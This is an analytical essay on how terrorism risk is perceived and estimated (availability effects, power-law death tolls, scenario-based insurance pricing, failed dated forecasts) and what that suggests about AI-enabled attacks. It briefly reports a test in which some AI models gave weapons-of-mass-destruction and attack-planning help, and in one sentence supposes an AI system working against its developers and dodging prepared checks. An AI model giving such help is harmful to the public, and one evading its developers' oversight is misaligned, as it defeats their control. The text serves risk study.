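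Even the word "terrorism" can distort a judgement. Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, asked people what they would pay for flight insurance. The average was about $14 for a policy covering death from terrorism and about $12 for one covering death for any reason. The second policy cannot be worth less, because it includes everything in the first. The gap is small and the purchases were hypothetical. The effect may not be specific to terrorism, because people in the same research would also pay more for hospital insurance covering "any disease or accident" than for insurance covering hospital stays for any reason. Naming a cause seems to help people think of examples. For the same reason, a detailed story about an attacker with a chatbot may seem more likely than the broad category of attack it belongs to, although it cannot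 be.

Fear can also kill people. In October 2001 passengers flew 20% fewer miles on US airlines than a year earlier. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, estimated how many people died because they drove instead of flying. In the eight months before the attacks, Americans drove 0.9% more than in the same months of 2000, which was normal growth. In the last three months of 2001 the increase was 2.8%, and on rural interstate highways, which carry much of the long-distance traffic, it was 5.2%. Driving stayed unusually high for about a year and then returned to normal.

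Gigerenzer estimated the deaths by comparing the number of fatal crashes in each month with the average for that month in the previous five years, allowing for a slight increase that had begun before the attacks. Over 12 months there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected. At 1.06 deaths per crash, this comes to 1,595 deaths, about six times the 256 people who died on the four hijacked planes.

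The figure is less certain than it looks. A reply to Gigerenzer's earlier paper, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, raises the possibility that he committed the ecological fallacy, which means drawing conclusions about individuals from totals for a whole population. National totals cannot show that the people who died on the roads would otherwise have flown. Fear was also not the only reason to drive, since new security checks had made flying less convenient. Later figures for individual states give the explanation some support. Driving increased more in states closer to New York and in states with more miles of highway per person, and road deaths tended to rise most where driving had increased most.

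This effect of fear also depends on what alternatives people have. After bombs on Madrid commuter trains killed about 200 people in March 2004, Spaniards avoided trains for two months, but they did not drive more, and fatal road accidents fell. Gigerenzer suggests this was because Spain had less of a car culture, better public transport and long experience of terrorism.

The American road deaths are better evidence that the fear caused harm than that it was irrational. A nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles normally carries about the same risk of death as driving 12 miles, but in October 2001 nobody knew whether more hijackings would follow.

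### Why unseen threats seem unlikely

The insurance market shows how quickly judgement can move from one extreme to the other. Before September 2001, American insurers included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies for almost no extra charge. Afterwards cover became very expensive, and some firms could not buy it at all. Insurers' huge recent losses would have raised the price anyway, but the old price suggests that they had barely considered the risk. *Sacrificing Civil Liberties to Reduce Terrorism Risks*, a study of people's beliefs about the danger after 2001, attributes the wide variation in their estimates to a lack of hard evidence. The uncertainty is also lopsided, because it includes tiny probabilities of extreme catastrophe.

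In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig and colleagues tested whether people treat a rare event differently when they learn about it from experience rather than from a description. They gave 100 students at the Technion, a university in Israel, choices between gambles for small amounts of real money. Half read a description of the odds. The others saw two buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see sample results before choosing one to play for money.

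In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who had read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had learned from experience. Rare prizes also had less influence on the students who had learned from experience. Given a choice between a 2.5% chance of winning 32 points and a 25% chance of winning 3, only 12% of them went for the bigger prize, compared with 64% of those who had read the odds.

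The students who learned from experience typically pressed the buttons only 15 times in all before deciding, and 78% of them saw the rare result less often than expected from its true odds. Small samples tend to have this effect. If 100 people each try a gamble with a 2.5% chance of winning eight times, about 82 of them will never win.

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that sampling error explains almost all of people's underweighting of rare events when they learn from experience. They repeated an earlier experiment with 46 students and also asked them to estimate the odds. The estimates closely matched what the students had seen, with a typical correlation of 0.97, and most of their choices made sense given those estimates. On this view, people give rare events plenty of weight once they know about them, but many never find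 out about them. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, replied that sampling error does not explain all of the underweighting.

This disagreement affects how officials can correct the error. If small samples are the whole problem, they can reduce it by studying longer periods and more countries, but if people also discount rare events that they have seen, more data will not be enough. A wider record also does little to help officials judge an attack that has never happened anywhere. If the risk of some catastrophic attack were 1 in 100 a year, an official with a 30-year career would have a 74% chance of retiring without having seen one, and could easily conclude that the warnings had been exaggerated.

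Hertwig and colleagues counted anything with a probability of 20% or less as rare, and their rarest prize came up once in 40 tries. Extrapolating from that to events that might happen once in a century or once in a thousand years is a big step. However, the sampling problem gets worse as events become rarer, so the experiment probably understates that problem.

Schelling warned against a slightly different mistake, confusing the unfamiliar with the improbable, in his preface to Roberta Wohlstetter's book on the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor. Students in the button experiment knew that each button could produce results they had not seen, but planners may never think of the relevant kind of attack and so won't look for evidence about it. Bergen believes this happened to the United States in 2001.

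Schelling's remark is a good reason to examine unfamiliar threats, but it doesn't help anyone choose among them. Terrorism with nuclear or biological weapons was unfamiliar too, and officials who took it very seriously after 2001 could have quoted Schelling to justify their concern.

### Whether fear beyond the death toll can be reasonable

Critics of the fear of terrorism usually compare deaths from terrorism with deaths from accidents. The philosopher Eran Fish accepts the numbers in *Why It Is Not Unreasonable to Fear Terrorism*. In 2016, one of Europe's deadlier recent years, terrorists killed about one person in every 3.7 million, and a European was 4,888 times as likely to die of a heart attack. But Fish thinks society can still be right to regard terrorism as a serious danger, and individuals can still be right to fear it.

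Fish first distinguishes the risk to each person from the danger to the population as a whole. Suppose a toxin found in many homes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a person exposed to it, and a chemical change reduces that to 1 in 10,000. The toxin has become less dangerous. Now suppose a gunman is about to fire one bullet into a crowd of 1,000 people, and another 9,000 join. Each person's risk has fallen by the same amount, but someone will still be shot. Fish thinks terrorism is more like the gunman, so a low risk per person may only mean that the population is large.

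The comparison works well for bombs and guns. A contagious disease is more like the toxin, because it can infect more people in a larger population. The risk per person would be a better guide for that kind of attack, and that risk would not be reassuringly low if the attack succeeded.

Fish also objects to treating all causes of death as interchangeable. Most people benefit from roads and so have good reason to accept some risk from other drivers, but nobody has a similar reason to accept being murdered for a political cause. Protecting people from violence is also one of the main duties of a state, whereas people can do a lot themselves to avoid drowning in the bath. These are good arguments for spending more to prevent a death from terrorism than a death from an accident, but they do not establish how much more. Someone could accept all of them and still think that a particular government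 had spent far too much.

Fish's argument about personal fear is more original. Daniel Kahneman, who helped discover the availability effect, recalled feeling uneasy near buses in Israel during a wave of suicide bombings, even though he knew his own risk was negligible. Fish thinks such fear need not be a mistake. A lottery ticket holder can be almost sure that the ticket will lose but does not know that it will, because the winning ticket has the same odds as every other. Similarly, a person in a population that terrorists attack at random has only the odds to rely on, and becoming a victim would not be a surprise that needs explaining. Fish thinks this leaves room for reasonable doubt, and therefore for some fear.

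The argument seems to apply too broadly. Even a driver who is always careful can rely on little more than the odds that a drunk driver won't hit them tomorrow, and few people think this justifies a special fear of roads. Fish's simpler points may be stronger. People reasonably fear for their relatives and fellow citizens as well as for themselves, and a moderate dislike of risk is not irrational.

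None of this excuses the errors that led to the Iraq war. Fish defends people who know the odds of terrorism and still fear it, but he also says that a real threat does not justify everything governments do in response. The administration made a factual error about whether Iraq had the weapons. With AI, too, knowing how much people should care about an attack does not help estimate how likely one is.

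### What the episode suggests about AI

Both kinds of error could affect judgements about AI. Hertwig and colleagues use vaccination as their example. Parents read that about one child in 14,000 will have seizures after a particular vaccine. Doctors know the same figure but have usually seen many children vaccinated without trouble. People who learn about AI-enabled attacks from detailed scenarios are somewhat like the parents, and people who have worked in laboratories or counterterrorism for decades without seeing such an attack are more like the doctors. This difference might explain some of the disagreement between the two groups, but it can't settle who is right because the true rate of AI-enabled attacks, unlike the seizure rate, is unknown.

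Sean Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI*, thinks that fear is the greater danger. Lawson, who has written a book on exaggerated warnings about cyberattacks, published the article on the 25th anniversary of the attacks, when several current and former officials were using the occasion to warn about AI. The House Intelligence Committee quoted testimony comparing AI with the "failure of imagination" that the 9/11 Commission found in the government of 2001. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, used the same phrase in the *New York Times*. Philip Bobbitt, a former strategic planner for President Clinton's National Security Council, predicted in the same newspaper that attackers would use AI to attack critical infrastructure and create a contagious pathogen.

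Lawson replies that officials before 2001 had too much imagination. With the Soviet Union gone, they worried about every conceivable new technological threat and did not know which to concentrate on. Cyberattacks and biological terrorism, the two dangers in Bobbitt's article, were already among their main concerns. Lawson saw some of this himself as a student in the summer of 1999, when he worked at a research centre in California and wrote most of the entries on Aum Shinrikyo for a database of chemical and biological terrorism. He believes stories of technological doom helped distract the government from al-Qaeda then, and that similar stories are a distraction now.

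He is right that these fears were common before 2001, which is evidence against the view that officials simply lacked imagination. It is harder to show that the fears caused officials to neglect al-Qaeda. Bergen blames a preoccupation with hostile states, and his explanation has more direct support, since the CIA's warnings reached senior officials, who discounted them. The fear of biological terrorism also had some basis. Someone attacked Americans with anthrax weeks after the hijackings, though the attack killed five people rather than thousands.

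Lawson's argument is also about priorities, so it depends on what is being neglected. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, suggests that people who uncritically believe warnings that AI could kill everyone will miss risks such as economic and social upheaval. That could be true even if AI made a biological attack much more likely, because a government can overlook one danger while worrying about another that is equally real.

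Other sceptics point to past false alarms. The CSIS commentary *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* describes claims that AI threatens human existence as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. One of its examples is the belief in the early 1970s that the earth could not support four billion people, when it now has eight billion. This argues from a base rate, but the reference class includes only warnings that proved wrong. A fair one would also include warnings that came true, such as the CIA's in 2001.

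Bergen describes a quarter-century of exaggerated warnings but thinks this time may be different, mainly because AI and synthetic biology are giving attackers new tools. He also says the danger feels like "a dystopian reality rather than politicized hype" because AI industry leaders, not politicians, are raising the alarm. In June 2026, for example, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that some AI systems now do better than PhD virologists on questions about highly technical laboratory procedures.

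This is a weak reason. It isn't quite accurate, because the House Intelligence Committee is made up of politicians, and Easterly and Bobbitt are former government officials. It also assumes that insiders are more trustworthy than politicians, which Bergen's own account of Iraq gives reason to doubt. The defectors who made false claims about Saddam's weapons were valued because they seemed to have inside knowledge.

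Warnings from AI industry insiders are more credible because insiders know things that others don't, and a company would not normally be expected to advertise the dangers of its own products. But a warning that a product is dangerously powerful is also a claim that it is powerful, which may appeal to investors and customers. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, describes the idea that AI could destroy humanity as a story that the industry has imposed. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he goes further, arguing that working in the industry makes people less reliable as commentators and that most of their predictions have been wrong.

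A warning is weaker evidence of danger if the same people would be likely to give it even without any danger. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI has made a mass-casualty attack much easier, and a 90% chance that industry leaders would say so if it had. If there were only a 10% chance that they would say so when it had not, their warning should raise the estimate from 10% to 50%. If that chance were 60%, because the warning suited them or because they were sincerely mistaken, the estimate should rise only to about 14%. Bergen in effect assumes something like the first case, and Ball assumes something like the second or an even higher chance of a false warning.

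Neither Ball's suspicion nor Bergen's trust, however, shows whether the warnings are true. The executives are well placed to know how their models do on tests of biological knowledge, but they have no special knowledge of how many terrorists want to cause an epidemic, or of how often a person with good advice still fails in the laboratory.

People outside the companies can check the claims about the models. Bergen cites research by Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit organisation that asked 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction. It found that 15 of them gave information beyond what was publicly available, and that a third gave real assistance with making such a weapon or planning an attack. These results are a better reason for concern than who is giving the warnings, though someone with the models' answers would still have to build a working weapon.

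In 2001, officials had good evidence that al-Qaeda wanted CBRN weapons, but they overestimated its ability to make them. Tests of AI models instead provide evidence about the help an attacker could get, and people who rely on them may make the opposite mistake of assuming that many attackers are waiting to use it.

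## Whether the size of past attacks predicts larger ones

After September 11, 2001, people estimating the chance of another attack on that scale had only one example to use. Some statisticians think the thousands of smaller attacks can help, because attacks become rarer in a regular way as the death toll rises. If this pattern continues beyond the deadliest attack on record, they can also use it to estimate the probability of even larger attacks.

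### The pattern in the death tolls

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, studied a database of terrorist attacks worldwide since 1968. By June 2006 it held 9,101 attacks that had killed someone. They killed 4.35 people on average, but the deadliest, on the World Trade Center, killed 2,749. (The database treats each target as a separate attack, so 11 September 2001 appears in it three times.)

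Death tolls from terrorist attacks vary far more around their average than people's heights do. If Americans' heights varied in the same way, with the same average as now, about 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man on record, one would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

The pattern is close to a power law, a type of heavy-tailed distribution. The frequency of attacks that kill x people is proportional to x^−α, and a smaller exponent α means that very large attacks are more common. The power law describes only the deadlier attacks, so the researchers had to decide where it begins. For each possible starting point, they found the exponent that made the actual death tolls most probable, then chose the starting point that gave the closest fit to the data. The exponent was 2.38, with a standard error of 0.06, for the 547 attacks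 that killed at least 12 people.

The chance that an attack kills at least x people falls more slowly than the chance that it kills exactly x, in proportion to x^−(α−1). If α is 2.4, a tenfold increase in x, such as from 100 deaths to 1,000, would make attacks of at least that size about 25 times (10^1.4) rarer.

Because the larger attacks each kill ten times as many people, they still account for 40% as many expected deaths as the smaller ones. An average over ordinary attacks is therefore misleading. On the same curve, half of all attacks that kill at least ten people kill fewer than 17, but the average is 35, and the deadliest tenth cause about half of the deaths. A few typical years of data would probably include none of the attacks that matter most.

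Attacks with chemical and biological weapons are an extreme case. The database had only 19 that hurt anyone, with an average of 274 people killed or injured. Without the Tokyo subway attack the average drops to 11. (The researchers think the casualty figure for Tokyo is too high, but even a much lower one would dominate the average.)

Political scientists had mostly tried to predict how many attacks a country would suffer. When Clauset and colleagues used a typical model of this kind to predict deaths, it did badly, never predicting as many as ten deaths for any attack.

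### How unusual was 11 September 2001?

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked how likely the World Trade Center attack would have seemed to someone who knew about all the others. They used a later version of the database, with 13,274 fatal attacks between 1968 and 2007, and removed the World Trade Center attack. The deadliest remaining attack was a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500 people in August 2007.

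The simplest version of the calculation starts with the 994 attacks that killed at least ten people. With an exponent of 2.4, the share of these that would kill at least 2,749 is (2,749/10)^−1.4, or about 1 in 2,600. The expected number of such attacks is therefore 994/2,600, or 0.38, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^−0.38, or 32%.

Their full method also accounts for the role of chance in any historical record. They made an artificial history by drawing attacks at random from the real one, so that some appeared several times and others not at all. They fitted a curve to it and calculated the chance of at least one attack as deadly as the one in New York. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results.

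The power law gave 30%, with a 90% confidence interval of 20% to 41%. Also letting the starting point of the curve vary raised the estimate to 35% and widened the interval to 18% to 67%. Two other curves, the stretched exponential and the log-normal, fitted the data about as well but fall faster at very high death tolls, and they gave 19% and 11%.

The range of 11% to 35% over 40 years is equivalent to an annual chance of between 1 in 340 and 1 in 90. An attack on this scale was unlikely in any given year, but the rest of the record suggests it was plausible over the whole period.

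The estimate depends heavily on the data. A second database, which uses a broader definition of terrorism, gave 53%, with an interval of 12% to 85%. For attacks in developed countries alone, the estimate was 3% or 23%, depending on where the curve began.

### The forecast for 2012 to 2021

Clauset and Woodard then estimated the chance that at least one attack between 2012 and 2021 would kill 2,749 or more people. They used three scenarios for how common terrorism would be instead of trying to predict it, since fatal attacks had risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

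| Curve | Estimate for 1968–2007 | Forecast with 400 fatal attacks a year | Forecast with 2,000 a year | Forecast with 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 4% | 19% | 64% |

No single attack in those ten years killed that many people. The closest case is the Islamic State's massacre of Yazidis around Sinjar in August 2014, which killed thousands by most estimates. But the killings took place over many days in many villages, and the database would count them separately. In one of six comments the journal published with the paper, all titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, Schoenberg (2013) warned that it can be hard to tell terrorism from war, or to say where one attack ends and the next begins.

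The outcome is weak evidence about which curve is right. With 2,000 fatal attacks a year, the chance of a decade without such an attack was 54% under the power law and 81% under the log-normal. Someone who had thought the two curves equally likely would now give the power law a probability of about 40%. The only forecast that looks clearly wrong is the one of 94%, and that could be because there were fewer than 10,000 fatal attacks a year.

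Mohler (2013) points out that the spread between 4% and 94% comes mostly from uncertainty about how many attacks there will be, and much less from the choice of curve. His own model predicted 1,000 to 3,000 attacks with at least ten deaths over the decade, which is consistent with the middle scenario.

The number of attacks is hard to predict because forecasts assume that the rate of attacks will stay stable. White (2013) illustrates the difficulty with assassinations of American presidents. There had been none by 1864, so a forecast based on that record would have been zero for the next 40 years. Assassins then killed three of the ten presidents who served between 1865 and 1901. A forecaster in 1902 using the previous 40 years would have expected about five assassinations in the twentieth century, but there was only one more, in 1963.

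### How much depends on a few attacks

The other attacks most like the one in New York are the deadliest ones, and there are very few of them. An analyst can fit a curve to these alone, which leaves little data, or include many smaller attacks that may be less relevant.

Reich and Porter (2013) showed how much this choice can matter. They fitted a more flexible curve than the power law to three sets of attacks. The estimated chance of an attack as large as New York's was 9% using the 853 attacks that killed more than ten people, 1% using the 102 that killed more than 50, and practically zero using the 33 that killed more than 100. Mohler found something similar for bombings, where the original estimate of 37% fell to about 4% when he fitted a separate curve to the 43 deadliest.

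Reich and Porter compare the problem to forecasting extreme rainfall in the southern United States. Most rain there comes from ordinary thunderstorms, but most extreme rain comes from tropical storms, so forecasters may learn little about tropical storms from records of thunderstorms. Reich and Porter doubt that 853 attacks are comparable to the one in New York.

In their *Rejoinder*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) answered that a flexible curve can easily follow accidental features of the data when only a few dozen attacks are left, and that statisticians have no settled rule for choosing where to start. This is a good reply to the estimate of zero, which rests on 33 attacks. Reich and Porter also accept that the power law's estimates change much less with the starting point. But a simple curve gives steadier estimates than a flexible one whether or not it is right, because it has less freedom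 to bend.

Their other argument is that, of these curves, only the power law has a published explanation of why terrorism would follow it. There are two such explanations. In one, longer planning makes an attack deadlier but also gives the authorities more time to stop it, and the balance between the two produces a power law. In the other, terrorist cells merge and break up until their sizes follow a power law, and the theory assumes that death tolls do the same. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009), which develops the second explanation, concedes that very little is known about the social and political processes involved. Neither explanation has been tested, so they give little reason to prefer the power law.

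The confidence intervals may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) ran the method on simulated data for which they knew the right answer. In four of six set-ups, the 90% intervals contained the right answer about 90% of the time. In the other two, they contained it only 64% and 71% of the time.

Gill (2013) doubts that attacks over four decades and many countries come from one stable process. Terrorism by home-grown groups, for example, declined sharply in Western Europe while it grew in India. He adds that the databases mostly record attacks that went ahead, not those that terrorists cancelled or police prevented. The estimates would therefore be too low for a kind of attack that police were worse at stopping.

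A power law also has no upper limit. Mohler calculated that, with an exponent of 2.4, there was a 5% chance that the deadliest of the 994 attacks would kill more than about 12,000 people and a 1% chance that it would kill more than about 37,000. He asked whether an attacker with a knife or a gun could kill that many. If not, the power law must stop holding above some death toll, at least for those weapons.

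### From thousands of deaths to millions

The same curve can give a probability for an attack that kills millions. With an exponent of 2.4, attacks that kill at least 3 million people are 1,000^1.4, or about 16,000, times rarer than attacks that kill at least 3,000. The simple calculation above implies a chance of about 1 in 120 a year for an attack that kills at least 3,000, so the chance of one that kills at least 3 million would be about 1 in 1.9 million a year. Multiplying each probability by its minimum death toll gives about 25 expected deaths a year for the smaller attack and fewer than two for the larger.

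This estimate is extremely sensitive to the exponent, which weakens a sceptic's case for worrying about ordinary terrorism instead. For chemical and biological attacks, Clauset and colleagues found an exponent of 1.5, which would make the larger attack only about 32 times rarer. That exponent is unreliable, since it comes from 19 attacks and counts the injured along with the dead. Still, the two exponents come from the same paper, and the estimates based on them differ by a factor of 500.

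The main problem is that a contagious disease kills by a different process from a bomb, and a better exponent would not solve it. A bomb can kill only people within its reach, but the toll of an epidemic depends mainly on how many others each infected person infects. If the average is 0.5, one initial case leads to two cases in all, counting the first. If it is 0.9, the total is ten, and if it is 0.99, the total is 100. Above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until immunity, changes in behaviour, treatment or vaccines stop it.

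A small change in a pathogen or in the public response can therefore raise the number of deaths from a handful to millions, and the death tolls of bombings and shootings provide no evidence of where that change occurs. The comparison with thunderstorms and tropical storms applies more strongly here than to the New York attack, which, like bombings and shootings, was a violent attack on people in one place. Past pandemics are a more natural source of evidence for the number of deaths.

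The true risk could be lower than 1 in 1.9 million a year if no terrorist group can make and release a suitable pathogen, or much higher if one can. The power law shows that an attack several times deadlier than the worst so far should not come as a great surprise, but it is not much use for estimating the risk of an attack a thousand times deadlier that works in another way.

### Pricing scenarios that have never happened

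Insurers have to estimate losses from attacks that have never happened. A US government programme gives them written descriptions of imaginary attacks for this purpose. One recent scenario was a car bomb that spread radioactive material in Atlanta. The programme gave insurers the street corner, the time and the wind direction, and asked them to estimate their likely losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

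*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this regularly for the dangers of advanced AI. The purpose is to counter what the paper calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst that has already happened. The paper divides possible disasters into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has thought of. The aim is to keep thinking of disasters in the third group so that people can estimate their probability.

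In each round, an agency writes a detailed scenario. A separate group of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, estimates how likely the scenario is and how much damage it would do, and revises its estimates in light of real events. The agency adds the results to its running estimate of the total risk and publishes the scenario and the figures.

Suppose underwriters estimate that an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $50 billion. The expected loss is $50 million a year. An analyst who relied on history and had only a one-in-five chance of thinking of the attack would, on average, count $10 million of that and miss $40 million.

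Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who does not use scenarios will underestimate the risk, but the result follows almost directly from their assumptions. In the basic model, they assume that underwriters' estimates are correct on average and that the analyst without scenarios overlooks some of the dangers. The proof does not show that real underwriters would be right on average about a biological attack. Carpenter and colleagues also consider underwriters who are too anxious, and find that one inflated estimate could then lead a regulator to restrict AI without good reason.

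Their main protection against this is to keep the writers and the underwriters apart. Someone who has spent weeks writing a vivid story is probably a poor judge of how likely it is, whereas an underwriter who did not write it can conclude that it is close to impossible. A detailed scenario also helps with prevention, because it can show where someone could have stopped the attack.

However, a scenario as detailed as a bomb at one street corner on one Tuesday morning has almost no chance of happening. Analysts need the probability of all attacks of roughly that kind, so they have to decide how many other streets, days and methods the scenario represents. If two scenarios overlap, adding their probabilities counts some attacks twice.

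The insurance programme is also a precedent for only half of the method, because it mainly has insurers estimate how much an attack would cost. They know a great deal about the value of buildings and the cost of medical care. Estimating the probability of an attack is harder, and the way insurers priced terrorism before September 2001 gives little confidence that they can do it well.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Writers may keep producing scenarios similar to those they already know, and no number of rounds will show how much risk remains in disasters nobody has imagined. Their model treats disasters as independent, although one successful attack might encourage others. Attackers could learn from published scenarios, and an AI system working against its developers might avoid the behaviour they had prepared for. The authors therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private,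 which would make them harder for outsiders to check.

The paper sets out a procedure and does not estimate the risk of any AI-enabled attack. According to the paper, the best way to find out whether the method is worthwhile is to try it. Even then, the results would be hard to judge. After a hurricane or a fire, an insurer can compare the claims with its estimate and correct its methods, but an underwriter of very rare attacks would seldom be able to do this.

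## Predictions of mass-casualty terrorism that have come due

A few warnings of mass-casualty terrorism came with dates, and some of those dates have passed, so anyone can check the predictions. The best known are a 2005 survey of security experts, an American commission's warning in 2008 and a bet between two scientists. Sceptics can fairly point out that the terrorist attacks these people feared did not happen. How much that should count against similar warnings about AI depends on exactly what each prediction was.

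### The experts who answered Senator Lugar

In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, chairman of the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in national security and the spread of weapons. The 85 who replied included Rolf Ekéus, who had led UN weapons inspections in Iraq; Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory; and the retired general Norman Schwarzkopf. Lugar left out serving members of the administration and promised not to say who had given which answer.

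*The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports results for four kinds of attack. The nuclear question covered any "attack involving a nuclear explosion", whether by a government or terrorists. The biological and chemical questions covered a "major" terrorist attack that "inflicts numerous fatalities", and the radiological question covered a dirty bomb affecting "a major portion of a city".

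| Attack | Median, next 5 years | Average, next 5 years | Median, next 10 years | Average, next 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

Lugar wrote that the combined risk of some such attack was "as high as 50%" over five years and as much as 70% over ten. People remember the 50% figure, which is not in the table. Lugar had not asked anyone to estimate a combined risk, but CBS News reported the 50% as the experts' own conclusion.

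Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, could not work out where the two figures came from. Treating the four risks as independent and combining their medians comes close, giving 48% over five years and 67% over ten. Lugar warned that the risks were not independent, so he may have meant the two figures as rough ceilings. If the same conditions make several kinds of attack likely at once, the combined risk is lower. On the medians, it could be as low as 25% over five years, the figure for a dirty bomb alone.

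The experts behind these averages also disagreed enormously. One put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at zero, and four said it was certain. Across all the questions about attacks, about 12% of answers fell between 50% and 59%, compared with about 4% in each of the ten-point bands on either side. Booker and colleagues suspect that many of these answers were exactly 50%, which people sometimes say when they have no idea.

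By 2024, according to Booker and colleagues, none of the attacks had happened. This depends a little on how the questions were worded. Al-Qaeda in Iraq used chlorine bombs in terrorist attacks, but these don't count because the explosions caused the deaths. Syrian government forces killed hundreds of people near Damascus with sarin in August 2013, but that doesn't count either because Lugar's chemical question covered only attacks by terrorists. An expert who had expected chemical weapons to kill many people within ten years would have been right, but a "yes" to Lugar's question would still have been wrong.

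Lugar stressed that his survey was not "a scientific poll", but most people who later cited him left that out. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) lists works that used the survey and quotes one that misstated the 29.2% chance of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world as the chance of one on the United States. That work then used the spread of answers to discuss how much the country should spend on defence.

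### The commission that named 2013

Three years later, a bipartisan commission set up by Congress made a bolder forecast. In *World at Risk* (Graham, Talent and Allison, 2008), it warned that unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency", terrorists would "more likely than not" attack some country with a weapon of mass destruction before 2014. Graham, the commission's chairman, specified in his Senate testimony, *Statement of Senator Bob Graham*, that the weapon could be nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological.

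The commissioners had spent six months on the subject and interviewed more than 250 people, Government Technology reported. But the Cato Institute complained that in over 100 pages they never explained how they got from the interviews to "more likely than not". It also noted that hundreds of news reports had led with the prediction. Henry Sokolski, one of the commissioners, also criticised the prediction, according to the Arms Control Association, although the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) still described it as unanimous. ASIS International's *Nuclear Threat* (2009) reported that several experts at a counterterrorism conference doubted the risk was so high.

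The forecast was not fully independent of Lugar's survey, because Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar of nuclear terrorism, had answered the survey and also sat on the commission. Together, the two forecasts are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if they came from entirely separate groups.

Whether the commission was wrong depends on what counts as using a weapon of mass destruction, because its forecast set no minimum number of deaths. The database that Tin and colleagues used records about 18 uses of CBRN weapons a year by non-state attackers, or around 90 in five years. If all of these count, the commission was predicting a near certainty. In April 2013, for instance, a man in Mississippi posted letters containing ricin to President Obama and a senator. American criminal law defines the term even more broadly. Prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using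 a weapon of mass destruction for an attack with a pressure cooker packed with explosives.

The forecast did not come true on its natural reading, as a prediction of an attack that kills a great many people. Hardly anyone who read it in 2008 can have thought it was about letters or pressure cookers.

The commissioners also predicted an attack only if the world failed to act, so they could credit prevention if none came. Governments did take some useful measures. But in January 2010 the commission gave the American government a failing grade for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack, so it evidently did not think the world had acted decisively. Some measures may have stopped an attack. But anyone who credits prevention would need to identify which measures stopped which attack, because a forecast can't be tested if every year without an attack counts as proof that the warning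 worked.

Even without the escape clause, "more likely than not" could mean anything from 51% to 99%. Someone who meant 51% put the chance of no attack at 49%, while a sceptic who gave an attack a 5% chance put it at 95%. When no attack came, that person had therefore done only about twice as badly as the sceptic.

### A bet on a million casualties

The British astronomer Martin Rees made his prediction in 2002 for a series of long-range bets that *Wired* magazine had started. *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet* quotes the version in his book *Our Final Hour*, where he staked $1,000 that by 2020 an instance of "bioerror or bioterror will have killed a million people". By bioerror he meant an accident that does as much harm as an attack.

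Rees worded his prediction differently on the Long Bets website, where he predicted that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". The casualties all had to occur within a six-month period beginning before 2021. One million casualties is an easier total to reach than one million deaths, and the detailed terms suggested including people who needed hospital treatment. In 2017 the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker bet $400 against him, with the winnings to go to charity.

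Rees thought that biotechnology would soon enable thousands or even millions of people to cause a catastrophe, and that regulations would be about as hard to enforce as drug laws. Pinker replied that the odds are against any extreme and specific event that has never happened before. He also thought that pessimists get too much credit for seeming serious, and that few people have both the malice and the skill to engineer a pathogen.

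Neither man gave a probability. Someone who takes an even bet to make money must think they have at least a 50% chance of winning, but Rees was not trying to make money. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, an article presenting both men's views, Rees (2021) calls it a bet he "fervently hoped to lose". His willingness to bet therefore shows that he took the danger seriously, but it doesn't show much about how likely he thought he was to win.

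COVID-19 caused more than a million confirmed deaths in the second half of 2020 alone, so it was clearly large enough to count for the bet. But Rees had excluded natural pandemics, so he would win only if the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and Pinker would win if it had jumped from animals to people.

When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, but the two men agreed at once to wait for better evidence. That summer they wrote that they might never be able to settle the bet.

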